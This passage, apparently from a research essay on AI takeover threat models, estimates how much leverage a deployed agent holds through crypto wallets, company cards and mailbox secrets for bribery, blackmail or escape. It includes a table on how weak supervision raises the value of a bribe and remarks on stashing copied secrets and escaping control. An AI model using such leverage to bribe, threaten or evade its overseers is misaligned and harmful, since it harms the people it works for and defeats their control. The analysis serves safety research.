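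Cryptocurrency can give an AI more control over money. Marino and Juels argue that nobody can normally freeze or reverse a blockchain transaction, so an AI with sole possession of a wallet's keys would come close to controlling its contents. They also note exceptions, such as the main stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value), whose issuers can freeze funds. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value on x402 moved in one of these, USDC. Businesses can also restrict an agent's wallet. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* recommends putting only a limited sum in it, capping how fast the agent can spend, and requiring two people to approve any rule change.

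Secrets are the hardest kind of leverage to take back. The freight company can close the agent's access to the mailbox, but that doesn't erase what the agent has already read. If the agent has copied an embarrassing email somewhere the company doesn't know about, it may still be able to use that copy. If the agent's only copy is in its working memory, the company can erase it by shutting the agent down.

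An AI that escapes from its developer can take only what it controls. Once the escape is known, it loses the company card, the connected mailboxes and most of its users' trust, just when it needs to pay for its own computers. An AI that doesn't escape keeps all of these, but it has to work under supervision.

### How much leverage, and for how long?

"Can words alone do it?" is still the right question about a chatbot with no tools or an AI that has escaped with nothing. For an agent with a card and a mailbox, it is more useful to ask how much leverage it has and how long it can keep it. The table extends the company card example by showing what a promise to pay the whole limit every month would be worth to someone who trusted the agent and didn't mind waiting.

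| Chance of losing the card each month | Average number of payments | Value with a $500 limit | Value with a $5,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | $500 | $5,000 |
| 20% | 4 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| 5% | 19 | $9,500 | $95,000 |
| 1% | 99 | $49,500 | $495,000 |

Supervision matters about as much as the card's spending limit. If the monthly risk falls from 20% to 5%, the promise becomes nearly five times as valuable, and even the $500 card could close the clerk's $8,000 gap. A company that sets a low limit but never reads its card statements may give its agent more leverage than it realises.

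In Anthropic's sample of agent actions, 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude made these judgements, and Anthropic couldn't see whether customers reviewed the results later. If the figures are right, a million actions would include about 270,000 with no sign of a human and 8,000 that nobody could undo. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and an agent that can send email has the means to send a blackmail threat.

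Starting from what a deployed AI realistically holds therefore makes the takeover stories somewhat more plausible. Such an AI could have a few hundred dollars, an occasional secret and an audience inclined to believe it. But it would need unusually generous limits or careless supervisors to pay a large bribe, or to make a threat that remains credible after someone reports it.

Both could become more common as people get tired of approving purchases. Robinhood's monthly spending cap is already optional. In *Giving agents the ability to pay* (Hill), the payments company Stripe describes a digital wallet that requires a person to approve each purchase an agent makes, but it plans to let people choose when agents can buy things without asking. An agent could gain a lot of leverage this way without becoming more persuasive.
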